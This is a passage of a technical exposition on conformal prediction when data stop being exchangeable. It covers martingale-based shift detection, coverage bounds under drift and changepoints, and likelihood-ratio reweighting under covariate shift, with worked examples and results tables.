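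The score affects detection speed far more than the alarm procedure does. Absolute error, the usual choice for prediction intervals, is slower than signed error because it discards the direction of the mistakes. The choice of procedure makes little difference here because the change comes early and the Simple Jumper loses only about 0.004 in log wealth per point before then. Its mild bets make it slower to detect a small shift. In the two-group example, they would gain less than 0.05 in log wealth per point, so it would need more than 100 points.

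To decide when to retrain a model, Vovk and colleagues propose splitting the training data into three folds and running one martingale for each fold, with a model trained on the other two. The user retrains when two of the three martingales reach 100, or when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach the model's intended lifespan, measured in cases. The martingales detect early changes, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics detect late ones.

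### Why the gambler sees only p-values

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves for binary data that a gambler cannot win by betting on the raw observations instead of first reducing each case to a p-value. Coin flips are exchangeable whatever the probability q of heads, so a valid bet must not be favourable for any q. If a bet multiplies the wealth by a after heads and by b after tails, then qa + (1 − q)b must be at most 1 for every q between 0 and 1. Letting q approach 1 shows that a is at most 1, and letting q approach 0 shows that b is at most 1. The wealth can therefore never rise, so the test has no power.

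This result does not apply to conformal martingales, because their wealth needs to be fair only to someone who sees the p-values and not the flips. The decision to stop must also depend only on the p-values, so a user who looks at the raw data to choose when to stop loses the guarantee.

Ramdas and colleagues instead use an e-process, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under every exchangeable distribution, whatever rule decides when to stop. Their e-process divides the average likelihood of the data, taken over models in which each coin flip depends on the previous one, by the highest likelihood that any single coin gives the data. The true coin's likelihood cannot exceed that maximum, so the ratio is never larger than the payoff of a fair bet against the true coin. A user who raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/δ therefore has at most a δ probability of a false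 alarm, even if they watch the raw data.

The e-process rejected exchangeability for a record of rainy and dry days in north London covering 4,404 days. It also gave overwhelming evidence of a change when the probability of heads rose from 0.1 to 0.4 after 5,000 flips, although it is designed to detect dependence between neighbouring flips. It has no power against a series that repeats two tails and two heads forever, because heads follows heads as often as it follows tails. Ramdas and colleagues consider conformal martingales particularly powerful for detecting abrupt changes.

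### Adapting before raising an alarm

An alarm is unnecessary if the prediction sets still work or a simple correction would repair them. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts its monitor to covariate shift. It runs one martingale on the inputs alone, scoring each input by its distance to the nearest earlier one, and another on the prediction errors. When the input martingale passes a threshold, a classifier starts to estimate the likelihood ratio between new and old inputs. The method then weights the old scores by this ratio in both the prediction sets and the p-values (a later section explains the weighting).

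From then on, the second martingale tests whether the distribution of the answer given the input is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct. The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Input martingale | Weighted error martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Covariate shift that weighting has corrected |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Low | High | Conditional shift |

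This diagnosis can fail because a mild covariate shift combined with a conditional shift would also make both martingales high.

Prinster and colleagues simulated a harmless covariate shift in medical spending data after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm even though coverage stayed at or above 90%. The weighted version narrowed its intervals, kept its coverage and stayed below the alarm threshold. On small photographs with altered brightness, the weighted version raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes, but it did when 70% of the images had the most severe alteration.

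The false-alarm guarantee requires correct weights, and it also requires that each case depend only on the values of earlier cases, not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this second condition, and a later version gives a counterexample with three observations. WATCH also stops adding new cases to its pool once it starts to adapt, which makes the p-values dependent. Since the weights are estimates, users should treat the bound as approximate and check the false-alarm rate on old data.

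### Tests for harmful shifts only

A conformal martingale can also raise an alarm when scores fall, even though coverage then rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test only whether a chosen risk, such as the error rate or the miss rate of prediction sets, has increased significantly. Their confidence bounds hold simultaneously at all times, so the user can check after every label.

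In the two-group example, the shift raises the miss rate from 10% to 29%, so the best bet that uses only hits and misses multiplies the wealth by 2.9 after a miss and by 0.79 after a hit. The natural log of the wealth then grows by 0.14 per point on average, and the bet needs about 33 labelled points, compared with 20 for the best bet on the full p-value. However, the bet on hits and misses is never favourable while the miss rate is 10% or less, so a harmless change cannot cause more false alarms than the guarantee allows.

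The test also needs a tolerance, because the random draw of calibration data can, through chance alone, produce a threshold with a miss rate of, say, 13%. A test of whether the miss rate exceeds 10% could correctly detect this, but retraining the model would be the wrong response.

Prinster and colleagues compared the approaches on three datasets with a conditional shift. The table gives the number of labelled cases between the shift and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs with weighted prediction sets.

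| Dataset | Conformal martingale | Miss-rate test | Shiryaev–Roberts on the martingale | Miss-rate change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The first two methods allow a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the other two allow one after an average of 20,000 cases. Under the stricter 1% limit, the martingale was three to five times faster. Under the looser limit, it was only slightly faster on the medical spending data and no faster on the bicycle hire data. The miss-rate methods need an extra set of held-out data, and their detector takes longer to compute as the stream grows.

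Small increases in risk take longer to detect. The expected delay of the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) depends inversely on the size of the increase. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average risk since deployment, so a long period of low risk can keep the average low after risk rises. For example, if 1,000 cases with a 10% miss rate are followed by 100 with a 29% miss rate, the average rises only to 11.7%.

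### Late labels, harmless alarms and silence

All the delays above, except those for input-only scores, count labelled cases. If a lender learns after a year whether a borrower has defaulted, a delay of 20 points means waiting a year and then for 20 outcomes to arrive. Betting only on the inputs avoids the wait for labels. In the two-group example, a bet on the group alone needs about 9 unlabelled cases, and on the wine data the input-only score was the fastest.

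But the same bet would win just as quickly if hard cases had the same scores as routine ones and coverage had not changed. The input detectors in the COVID-19 study also flagged a task that lost no coverage. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reviews monitors, including some that use a second model to predict errors on unlabelled cases. These methods depend on the second model staying reliable after the shift, which unlabelled data alone cannot establish.

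The order of the data may also trigger an alarm. If a hospital processes emergency cases at night and routine ones by day, the stream is not exchangeable even when every week is alike. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new cases in batches of reasonable size to remove such patterns. *The Premise Is the Problem* studies a harder case, in which the monitor uses the errors of a forecasting model that updates itself as it runs. Errors in forecasts for overlapping periods are related even when the process is stable, and the updating can strengthen this dependence.

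The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence for exchangeability than an alarm is against it. A test may miss a shift because the shift is too recent, the bets are poorly chosen, or the deviation is too brief, as when only the first flip in a series comes from a different coin. Some lasting changes cannot be detected from the p-values at all. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change after which the p-values remain uniform, even though the score uses full knowledge of the old distribution.

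A variant of the two-group example shows how this can hide harm. Suppose that hard cases fall from 10% to 5% of the total, but their scores become uniform on [1, 2]. The overall distribution of scores does not change, so the p-values stay uniform and average coverage stays at 90%. But coverage of hard cases falls from 47% to zero. A separate martingale for hard cases, which compares them only with earlier hard cases, would detect the change quickly. At first nearly every p-value would be below 0.5, so betting on p-values in that range would almost double the wealth each time, and seven or eight hard cases would bring it to 100.

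## Bounds on the coverage lost without exchangeability

A conformal martingale can show that data are no longer exchangeable, but its wealth does not measure how much coverage is lost. Barber and colleagues prove a bound on that loss for data with any joint distribution, so the bound applies to drift, sudden changes and dependence. Their method also lets the user give more weight to the calibration examples most likely to resemble the new case.

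### The theorem

Before seeing the data, the user gives each calibration example a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1. The new case has weight 1. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares:

rᵢ = vᵢ / (v₁ + … + vₙ + 1) for a calibration example, and rₙ₊₁ = 1 / (v₁ + … + vₙ + 1) for the new case.

The threshold is the smallest calibration score t for which the examples scoring t or less have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If the combined share of all n examples is less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite. When every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

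Let S be the vector of all n + 1 scores, ending with that of the new case, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same vector with the i-th and last scores swapped. Write dᵢ for the total variation distance between the distributions of S and S⁽ⁱ⁾. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (r₁d₁ + … + rₙdₙ).

The coverage gap is at most a weighted sum of distances, so an example that differs greatly from the new case adds little to this bound if its weight is small. For exchangeable data every distance is zero, so fixed weights preserve the coverage guarantee. However, they make the threshold less stable because the effective sample size is smaller. Setting all the weights to zero would make the bound zero but the threshold infinite.

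If no two scores are equal, there is a matching upper bound:

coverage < 1 − α + rₙ₊₁ + (r₁d₁ + … + rₙdₙ).

So a mild departure from exchangeability can cause only mild undercoverage or overcoverage, but the theorem does not determine which. Coverage falls below the target if the answers become noisier over time and rises above it if they become less noisy.

### The proof by a random swap

A position in a score vector is strange if its score is above the weighted 1 − α quantile of the whole vector, with the shares r as weights. In any vector, the shares of the strange positions sum to at most α. The proof connects a miss to a strange position.

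1. Draw a position K at random, independently of the data, with probability rᵢ for position i. Swap the K-th score with the last one. (If K is n + 1, nothing moves.)
2. If the prediction set misses the truth, K is strange in the swapped vector. The new case's score now sits at position K, and it was above the threshold. That threshold treats the new case's share rₙ₊₁ as if it lay at infinity. In the swapped vector this share lies on finite scores instead: r_K of it on the new case's score and the rest on the K-th calibration score. Moving share downwards cannot raise the quantile, so the new case's score is still above it. This step needs rₙ₊₁ to be at least r_K, which is why no weight may exceed 1.
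3. Because K is independent of the data, the probability that K is strange in the swapped vector is the sum of rᵢ × P(position i is strange in S⁽ⁱ⁾).
4. Replacing S⁽ⁱ⁾ by S changes each of these probabilities by at most dᵢ. After the replacement, the sum is the expected share of strange positions in S, which is at most α. The miss rate is therefore at most α + r₁d₁ + … + rₙdₙ.

The third step fails if the weights depend on the scores. Suppose a user looks at the scores of exchangeable data and gives weight 1 to the lower half and 0 to the rest. The 90% quantile of the lower half is the 45% quantile of the whole, so coverage falls to 45%. Weights may depend on information that was fixed beforehand, such as the time or place of each observation. For other random weights, the theorem holds if each distance is computed conditionally on the weights. Likelihood-ratio weights, which depend on the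 inputs, need a different argument, which the next section gives.

### What the distances measure

The distances between scores can be much smaller than the corresponding distances between raw data. In the two-group example, cases are independent, so swapping affects only one calibration case and the new case. The event "the first is routine and the second is hard" has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before the swap and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 after it, so the raw-data distance is 0.4. For the scores, the event "the first is at most 1 and the second is above 1" has probabilities 0.2375 and 0.0375, so the distance is 0.2. With equal weights and a 90% target, the bound guarantees 50% coverage using the raw-data distance and 70% using the score distance, while the true coverage is 71%.

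The second guarantee is nearly exact because the threshold of 0.947 is close to 1, where the two cumulative distributions of scores differ most. For a 50% target, the threshold would be 0.526 and the gap would be 10.5 points, but the bound would still be 20 points.

Barber and colleagues also show that, for independent data, the swap distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between a calibration example and the new case. In this example, d = 0.2 gives a bound of 0.36, which lowers the guarantee to 54%. For independent cases with a single shift from P to Q, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* shows directly that the coverage gap is at most d.

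Dependence between inputs can widen the gap between the raw-data distance and the residual distance. Suppose that each day's temperature depends on the day before, and that a linear model predicts electricity use from temperature with independent normal errors. Swapping two days leaves a visible break in the temperature record, so the raw-data distance stays well above zero however long the record is. But Barber and colleagues prove that the distance between residual vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer instead of setting calibration data aside.

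The theorem's bound can also be small when the dataset as a whole is far from exchangeable. If the data were within total variation distance δ of some exchangeable dataset, the coverage gap would be at most δ, but δ is seldom small for a long series. Barber and colleagues give the example of coin flips whose probability of heads alternates between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. The probabilities for any two flips differ by at most 2ε, so the coverage gap is at most 4ε, or 4 percentage points for ε = 0.01. Yet the series as a whole is far from exchangeable. One test pairs each odd flip with the even flip after it and counts how often the even flip is higher, with heads as 1, tails as 0, and ties settled by a fair coin. Among 100,000 pairs, an exchangeable series would give a count of about 50,000, with a standard deviation of 158, while the alternating series gives about 51,000.

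### Drift and changepoints

For data that arrive in order, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that decay geometrically, vᵢ = ρⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ with ρ below 1.

Suppose first that independent cases drift gradually, so that each step back in time adds at most ε to the distance from the new case. The coverage gap is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2 percentage points when ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. With equal weights, the bound is εn, which is 10 percentage points for 1,000 examples at the same ε and grows with each older example kept.

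If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, the coverage gap is at most ρᵏ, even if the older examples are completely different from the new ones. This bound is approximately the share of the weight that the older examples retain. For ρ = 0.99 and k = 300 it is 0.05, but for k = 50 it is 0.61, which guarantees almost nothing. With faster decay the bound shrinks sooner, falling to 0.05 after 100 steps for ρ = 0.97.

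The drawback is a smaller effective sample size, which for a long record is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), or 199 for ρ = 0.99 and 66 for ρ = 0.97. The new case's share of the total weight always exceeds 1 − ρ, and the threshold is infinite whenever that share exceeds α. So with ρ = 0.99, no amount of data gives a finite threshold for an error rate of 1% or less.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for geometric decay. It derives weights that keep the bound small while staying spread out, as measured by entropy. These weights decrease exponentially with the distance dᵢ, so they decay geometrically with age if distance grows linearly with age. The user must still choose how much spread to require, which determines ρ. The paper also extends the theorem from misses to any bounded loss that cannot increase as the prediction set grows, such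 as the share of correct labels left out.

### Results with fixed weights

Barber and colleagues tested three versions of full conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target. The first is unweighted, the second computes the threshold using weights with ρ = 0.99, and the third also uses those weights to fit the model. A model that favours recent points makes the scores non-exchangeable even when the data are exchangeable, so the third version swaps the time labels of the new case and a randomly drawn example before fitting, as in the proof. Split conformal prediction doesn't need this swap because its model is fitted on separate data.

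The simulations use sequences of 2,000 points in which the response depends linearly on the inputs, with coefficients that stay fixed, jump twice or drift steadily. The real data are 3,444 morning readings from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999, and the response is the electricity transferred between them. The table gives coverage, with average interval width in brackets.

| Data | Unweighted | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
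|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no shift | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulated, two changepoints | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulated, steady drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |

Weighting the threshold recovers most of the lost coverage but widens the intervals. Weighting the model as well makes the intervals narrower than unweighted intervals wherever there is a shift, because the model becomes more accurate. On exchangeable data, the weights widen the intervals by only 2% to 4%.

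A third test uses the 2020 US presidential election. Counties report their votes at different times, so a forecaster must predict late results from early ones. Barber and colleagues trained on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes since 2016 for the other 1,957. They gave more weight to counties whose 2016 demographics resembled those of the county being predicted, with an effective sample size of about 100. These weights count as fixed because they use only data from before the election.

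| Model | Unweighted | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Quantile regression | 78.2% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

Coverage improves but stays at least 6 points below the target. In the time series, the weights favour the latest examples, which come from almost the same distribution as the next case. The election data may contain no such close matches, since every training county lies in a different region from the test counties. Demographic similarity evidently did not make up for the difference in region.

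### Bounds that samples can estimate

Total variation distance is hard to estimate from data. If scores are continuous, two finite samples share no values, so the distance between their empirical distributions is always 1, even when both samples come from the same distribution. Other distances avoid this problem.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a natural choice because it bounds the coverage gap at every threshold and never exceeds the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves coverage bounds based on such distances for finite calibration sets, including sets whose examples have different distributions.

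Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound the coverage gap using the Wasserstein distance W, which for scores is the area between the cumulative distributions of the calibration and test scores. If the density of the calibration scores is at most L everywhere, the gap is at most √(2LW). They split W into a part due to the change in inputs and a part due to the change in the relation between inputs and answers. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) uses a Wasserstein distance to bound the average, over inputs, of the gap at each input.

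In the two-group example, W is 0.2 and L is 0.95, so the bound is √0.38 ≈ 0.62. The table compares this bound with the others. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), since total variation is at most √(KL/2).

| Basis of the bound | Bound on the gap | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between scores | 0.62 | 28% |
| Total variation between raw data | 0.40 | 50% |
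| Kullback–Leibler divergence between scores (0.144) | 0.27 | 63% |
| Total variation between scores | 0.20 | 70% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between scores | 0.20 | 70% |
| True gap | 0.19 | 71% |

Xu and colleagues favour Wasserstein distance because total variation ignores where on the scale two distributions differ. Across test sets drawn from six datasets on aircraft noise, traffic and epidemics, Wasserstein distance had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 with the coverage gap, compared with 0.37 to 0.88 for total variation. But they averaged the gap over coverage targets from 10% to 90%. Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, and the averaged gap is close to such an area, so the result is weak evidence about the gap at a single target such as 90%.

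Wasserstein distance may be more useful for training models than for certifying coverage. Xu and colleagues add it to the training objective, so that the model's scores change less between groups of data, and also use likelihood-ratio weights. When the deployment data were unknown mixtures of the training groups, their method reduced the average coverage gap to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. However, it also made larger prediction errors, so its sets were wider than those of ordinary conformal prediction.

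*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* bounds the total coverage gap, which is the average gap over all targets from 0 to 100%. The bound is the vertical distance between the two curves, averaged over the calibration scores. For the two groups, the bound is 10 points, and with a large calibration set the average gap is also exactly 10 points. The gap at the 90% target is almost twice as large, so a small total gap does not guarantee a small gap at any particular target.

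Computing any of these distances between scores requires labels from deployment. With 1,000 labelled examples from each distribution, the error terms in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* add about 9 points to the estimated bound at 95% confidence. Measuring coverage directly on the same 1,000 deployment labels gives a margin of error of about 2 points, so someone with that many labels has little use for the bound at a single target.

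The same paper also derives a bound that doesn't require deployment labels. A classifier assigns a score to every class, so the unknown true score must lie between the lowest and highest. This range gives very little information for a single target, because an unlabelled case is certain to be covered only if its set contains every class. The paper describes its bound for a single target as loose and of limited practical use, but it reports better results from using the bound on the total gap to learn calibration weights.

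One version of the method takes the lowest and highest scores as limits. Another instead uses the score of one label drawn from the model's probabilities and the score of another drawn uniformly at random. These two scores are not guaranteed to be limits, although they usually were in the experiments. The table gives coverage at a 90% target, with average set size in brackets, for the iWildCam photographs and artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs (ImageNet-C). The last column shows what calibration with deployment labels would achieve.

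| Data | No correction | Lowest and highest scores | Model and random labels | Deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% (24) | 85.2% (38) | 88.2% (46) | 90.0% (52) |
| ImageNet-C, mildest | 78.7% (3) | 92.7% (18) | 94.8% (29) | 89.8% (11) |
| ImageNet-C, medium | 58.7% (3) | 89.4% (72) | 93.5% (123) | 89.9% (80) |
| ImageNet-C, most severe | 29.8% (3) | 74.7% (151) | 84.0% (266) | 89.7% (339) |

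The improvement is large, but the learned weights depend on the data, so the fixed-weight theorem does not apply to them. Coverage is above the target under mild corruption and below it under severe corruption. With little or no shift, the learned weights can make coverage worse, so the paper advises checking for a shift first.

### Unknown distances and small error rates

The main objection to the theorem is that users rarely know the distances in it. Barber and colleagues reply that choosing sensible weights takes only qualitative knowledge, for example that recent data are more relevant than old data. This is a good defence of the weights, and the electricity results support it, but it does not give users a number they could report as guaranteed coverage.

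Calculating a numerical value for these bounds requires a further assumption. The drift bound needs a value for ε, the most that the distribution can change in one step. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) studies many units observed over time and, under a model of how their data arise, bounds each swap distance by a multiple of the distance between two units' mean profiles. Someone who can justify a total bound of 0.02 on the coverage loss can run the method at α = 0.08 and keep a 90% guarantee. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrected guarantees debatable, because the correction does not shrink as the calibration set grows unless the distributions also move closer together. A later section describes prediction sets built to be valid for every distribution within a stated distance.

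Small error rates make the problem worse. If α is 0.01 and the bound on the gap is 0.2, the guaranteed miss rate is 21%, and no stricter choice of α can bring it down to 1%. Barber and colleagues offer a second bound for this situation, in which the miss rate grows by a factor. Suppose that cases are independent, that the model treats them all alike, and that each calibration example comes from the deployment distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution otherwise. Then

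miss rate ≤ α / (1 − ε).

In the worst case, the contaminating examples all have low scores. The fraction α of calibration scores above the threshold then comes entirely from good examples, so α/(1 − ε) of the good examples score above it. With α = 0.01 and 20% contamination (ε = 0.2), the miss rate is at most 1.25%.

The two-group example fits this description with ε = 0.8. Its calibration data are equivalent to a mixture of 20% deployment data, half routine and half hard, and 80% extra routine cases. The miss rate is therefore at most 5α, where 5 is also the largest likelihood ratio in the example. For α = 0.1, this bound is 50%, which is looser than the additive bound of 30%. For α = 0.01, it is 5%, compared with 21% for the additive bound. The threshold at α = 0.01 is 1.8, which covers exactly 95% of deployment cases, so the 5% bound cannot be improved here.

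This bound works when the calibration data contain too many cases of one kind, such as faulty sensor readings, but fails when they lack a kind of case that occurs in deployment. If 1% of deployment cases are of a kind absent from the calibration data, no ε below 1 fits and the bound is useless. The additive bound, though, still limits the extra miss rate to 1 percentage point.

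## Reweighting calibration data when the likelihood ratio is known

Fixed weights can shrink the coverage gap, but the user rarely knows how much of it remains. Weighted conformal prediction removes the gap if only the input distribution has changed and the user knows the likelihood ratio w. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the method, which weights each calibration score in proportion to w at its input. Because these weights depend on the data, the guarantee needs a new proof.

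### Which card is the new case?

If the data are exchangeable and the n calibration examples are shuffled together with the new case and its true answer, each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new case. Under covariate shift, an example is more likely to be the new case if its input is common in deployment and rare in calibration.

To find the exact probability, let p and q be the densities of P and Q, and let z₁, …, zₙ₊₁ be the cards, with inputs x₁, …, xₙ₊₁. If card i is the new case, the density of the data is q(zᵢ) times the product of p over the other cards. Since q(zᵢ) = w(xᵢ)p(zᵢ), this equals

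w(xᵢ) × p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ₊₁).

The product of the p terms is the same whichever card is the new case, so it cancels:

P(card i is the new case) = rᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

Given the unordered set of calibration and test points, the new score takes the value Sᵢ with probability rᵢ, so it is at or below the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution with probability at least 1 − α. Averaging over all possible sets gives the marginal coverage guarantee.

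In practice, we don't know the true answer on the new card, so we can't compute its score. The method therefore places that card's share, rₙ₊₁, at infinity. Moving share upwards cannot lower the quantile, so the guarantee still holds.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove this for a wider class of data, which they call weighted exchangeable. The joint density of such data is a product w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁), where g does not depend on the order of its arguments. Under exchangeability every weight function is 1, and under covariate shift only the last one differs from 1.

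The cancellation depends on two conditions:

- **The distribution of the answer given the input must not change.** Otherwise the ratio q/p depends on the answer as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any known ratio of inputs and answers, but a user would seldom know such a ratio.
- **Q must put no mass where P has none.** For an input that could never occur in calibration the ratio is infinite, and the only safe set contains every answer.

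On the other hand, the user needs w only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels in the shares.

Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the weighted method has no general upper bound on its coverage. The weighted distribution can jump by as much as the largest share of the total weight held by a single point, so a few heavily weighted points may push coverage well above the target.

### The procedure

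1. Compute the calibration scores as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
2. Compute w at every calibration input and at the new input, and divide each of these n + 1 weights by their total to get the shares.
3. Find the threshold from the shares as with fixed weights: it is the smallest calibration score at which the running total of shares reaches 1 − α, or infinity if the total never does. Then build the prediction set as usual.

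The total includes the new input's weight, so the threshold can differ between new inputs. A user who wants a single threshold can leave that weight out. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that this has a negligible effect on coverage in large samples if w has a finite variance, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. With 10 equally weighted examples and a 90% target, leaving the weight out sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which covers only 9/11 of new inputs, or 82%.

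### The two groups, reweighted

In the two-group example, the weights are 0.556 for a routine case and 5 for a hard one. With a large calibration set, the weighted scores have the same distribution as the deployment scores. All routine scores are below 1, so the threshold t solves

0.5 + 0.5 × t/2 = 0.9, which gives t = 1.6.

Coverage returns from 71% to 90%.

Suppose that a calibration set has 89 routine examples and 10 hard ones, so the weights sum to 99.4. A new routine case brings the total to 100, and the calibration scores above the threshold can then weigh at most 9.4 in total. Each hard case weighs 5, so two would exceed that limit. The threshold is therefore normally the second-highest hard score, and the 89 routine cases have almost no influence on it.

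The threshold of 1.6 covers every routine case but only 80% of hard ones. If every deployment case were later hard, coverage would fall to 80% unless the user computed new weights. Separate thresholds of 0.9 for routine cases and 1.8 for hard ones avoid this. They are also smaller on average (1.35 against 1.6), so with a score such as absolute error they give narrower intervals on average. Separate thresholds are therefore better than weighting for a few known groups with plenty of data in each. Weighting is more useful when inputs are continuous or the groups are too small to calibrate separately.

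The weights also make the sample less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(xₙ)²).

For the two groups, the effective sample size is about n / (0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5²) = 0.36n, or about 360 for 1,000 calibration examples.

### Experiments with the true weights

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. The five inputs include the sound's frequency and the angle of attack. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and kept half for testing. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data with probabilities proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁), where x₁ and x₅ are the first and fifth inputs. This meant they knew the true likelihood ratio up to a constant.

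With a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. The true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

Coverage varied more between splits with the weights than it did for the ordinary method without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues reran the ordinary method on unshifted data, using only as many calibration points as the effective sample size. The spread in coverage was then almost the same, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation. The weighted intervals were still longer than those in this matched comparison because the regression had been fitted to the old inputs, and weighting the calibration scores corrects the coverage without adjusting the model.

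*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) ran a similar comparison at several strengths of shift, again with a 90% target, using a model that predicts how a robot's state changes at each step.

| Data | Unweighted coverage | Coverage with true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| Robot, mild shift | 81.6% | 90.5% |
| Robot, medium shift | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Robot, strong shift | 55.0% | 91.0% |

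The same weights can also produce a full predictive distribution, which gives the probability that the answer lies below any given value. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) tried this on the wing data and on simulated data in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*. The simulations suggested that the probabilities were correct under the shift, but the paper left this as a conjecture. The card argument appears to prove it when the scores treat all examples symmetrically. Given the deck, the new score is a draw from the weighted distribution, so its weighted rank is exactly uniform once a random number spreads each share evenly.

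### What a large shift costs

In large samples, the effective sample size is n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P, which equals the variance of w in the calibration data. This divergence can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

Suppose the inputs are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of each shifts by 0.5. With d inputs, 1 + χ² is exp(0.25d), so 1,000 calibration points have an effective sample size of about 779 with one input, 82 with 10, and 7 with 20. No single input shifts far, but the likelihood ratios multiply across inputs, and a few calibration points get most of the weight.

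Knowing the ratio exactly does not avoid this cost. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that, for any shift and any rule for choosing a threshold, there is a distribution of scores for which the training-conditional coverage misses the target by an amount of order

√((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n).

This is a worst case over scores. If the inputs that shifted are unrelated to the scores, an unweighted threshold keeps its coverage and the weights only add noise.

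Effective sample size can also understate how much coverage varies, because it doesn't account for where the heavily weighted scores fall. In the two-group example with 999 calibration examples, it implies a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The large-sample formula in Pournaderi's work gives 2.1 points, compared with just under 1 for ordinary calibration without a shift. Effective sample size gives too low a figure here because every score near the threshold of 1.6 belongs to a hard case, and hard cases have the largest weights.

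A more cautious measure of effective sample size divides n by the average ratio among the fraction α of deployment cases with the largest ratios. For the two groups that average is 5, so 1,000 examples count as 200, which matches the 2.1 points. Pournaderi also considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of deployment. Its ratio is about 21, but 1 + χ² is only 1.2, which gives an effective sample size of 83% of n. The cautious measure gives 19% with α = 0.05. If the misses are concentrated in the subgroup, the true effective sample size is closer to 19% of n.

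The error in coverage no longer shrinks like 1/√n if χ² is infinite, as it is for normal inputs whose variance in deployment is at least twice that in calibration. Pournaderi shows that the usual rate requires only a finite χ², so the likelihood ratio can be unbounded.

When the likelihood ratio w is known exactly, a correction can slightly reduce the variability of coverage. It uses the fact that w has mean 1 under P, whereas its sample average differs from 1 by chance. For the two groups, the correction would cut the standard deviation of coverage by only about 3%, and the exact marginal guarantee would no longer hold.

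### Infinite sets

As with fixed weights, the threshold is infinite whenever the new case's share exceeds α. The calibration weights sum to about n, so a new case with ratio w needs roughly

n ≥ w(1 − α)/α

calibration examples for a finite set. With a 90% target this is 9w. A ratio of 5 needs about 45 examples and a ratio of 1,000 needs about 9,000. With a 99% target the requirement is 99w.

In the two-group example with 50 calibration examples, a hard case gets an infinite prediction set whenever three or fewer of the 50 are hard, which happens with one calibration set in four. Routine cases in the same deployment still get finite prediction sets.

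Infinite prediction sets always contain the true value, so they can make average coverage higher than coverage among the finite sets, which are the only usable ones. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction*, simulated this with a single normally distributed input and 10, 50 or 100 calibration examples. As they moved the calibration mean away from the deployment mean, overall coverage stayed above 90%, but a growing share of the sets were infinite, and coverage among the finite sets fell below 90%.

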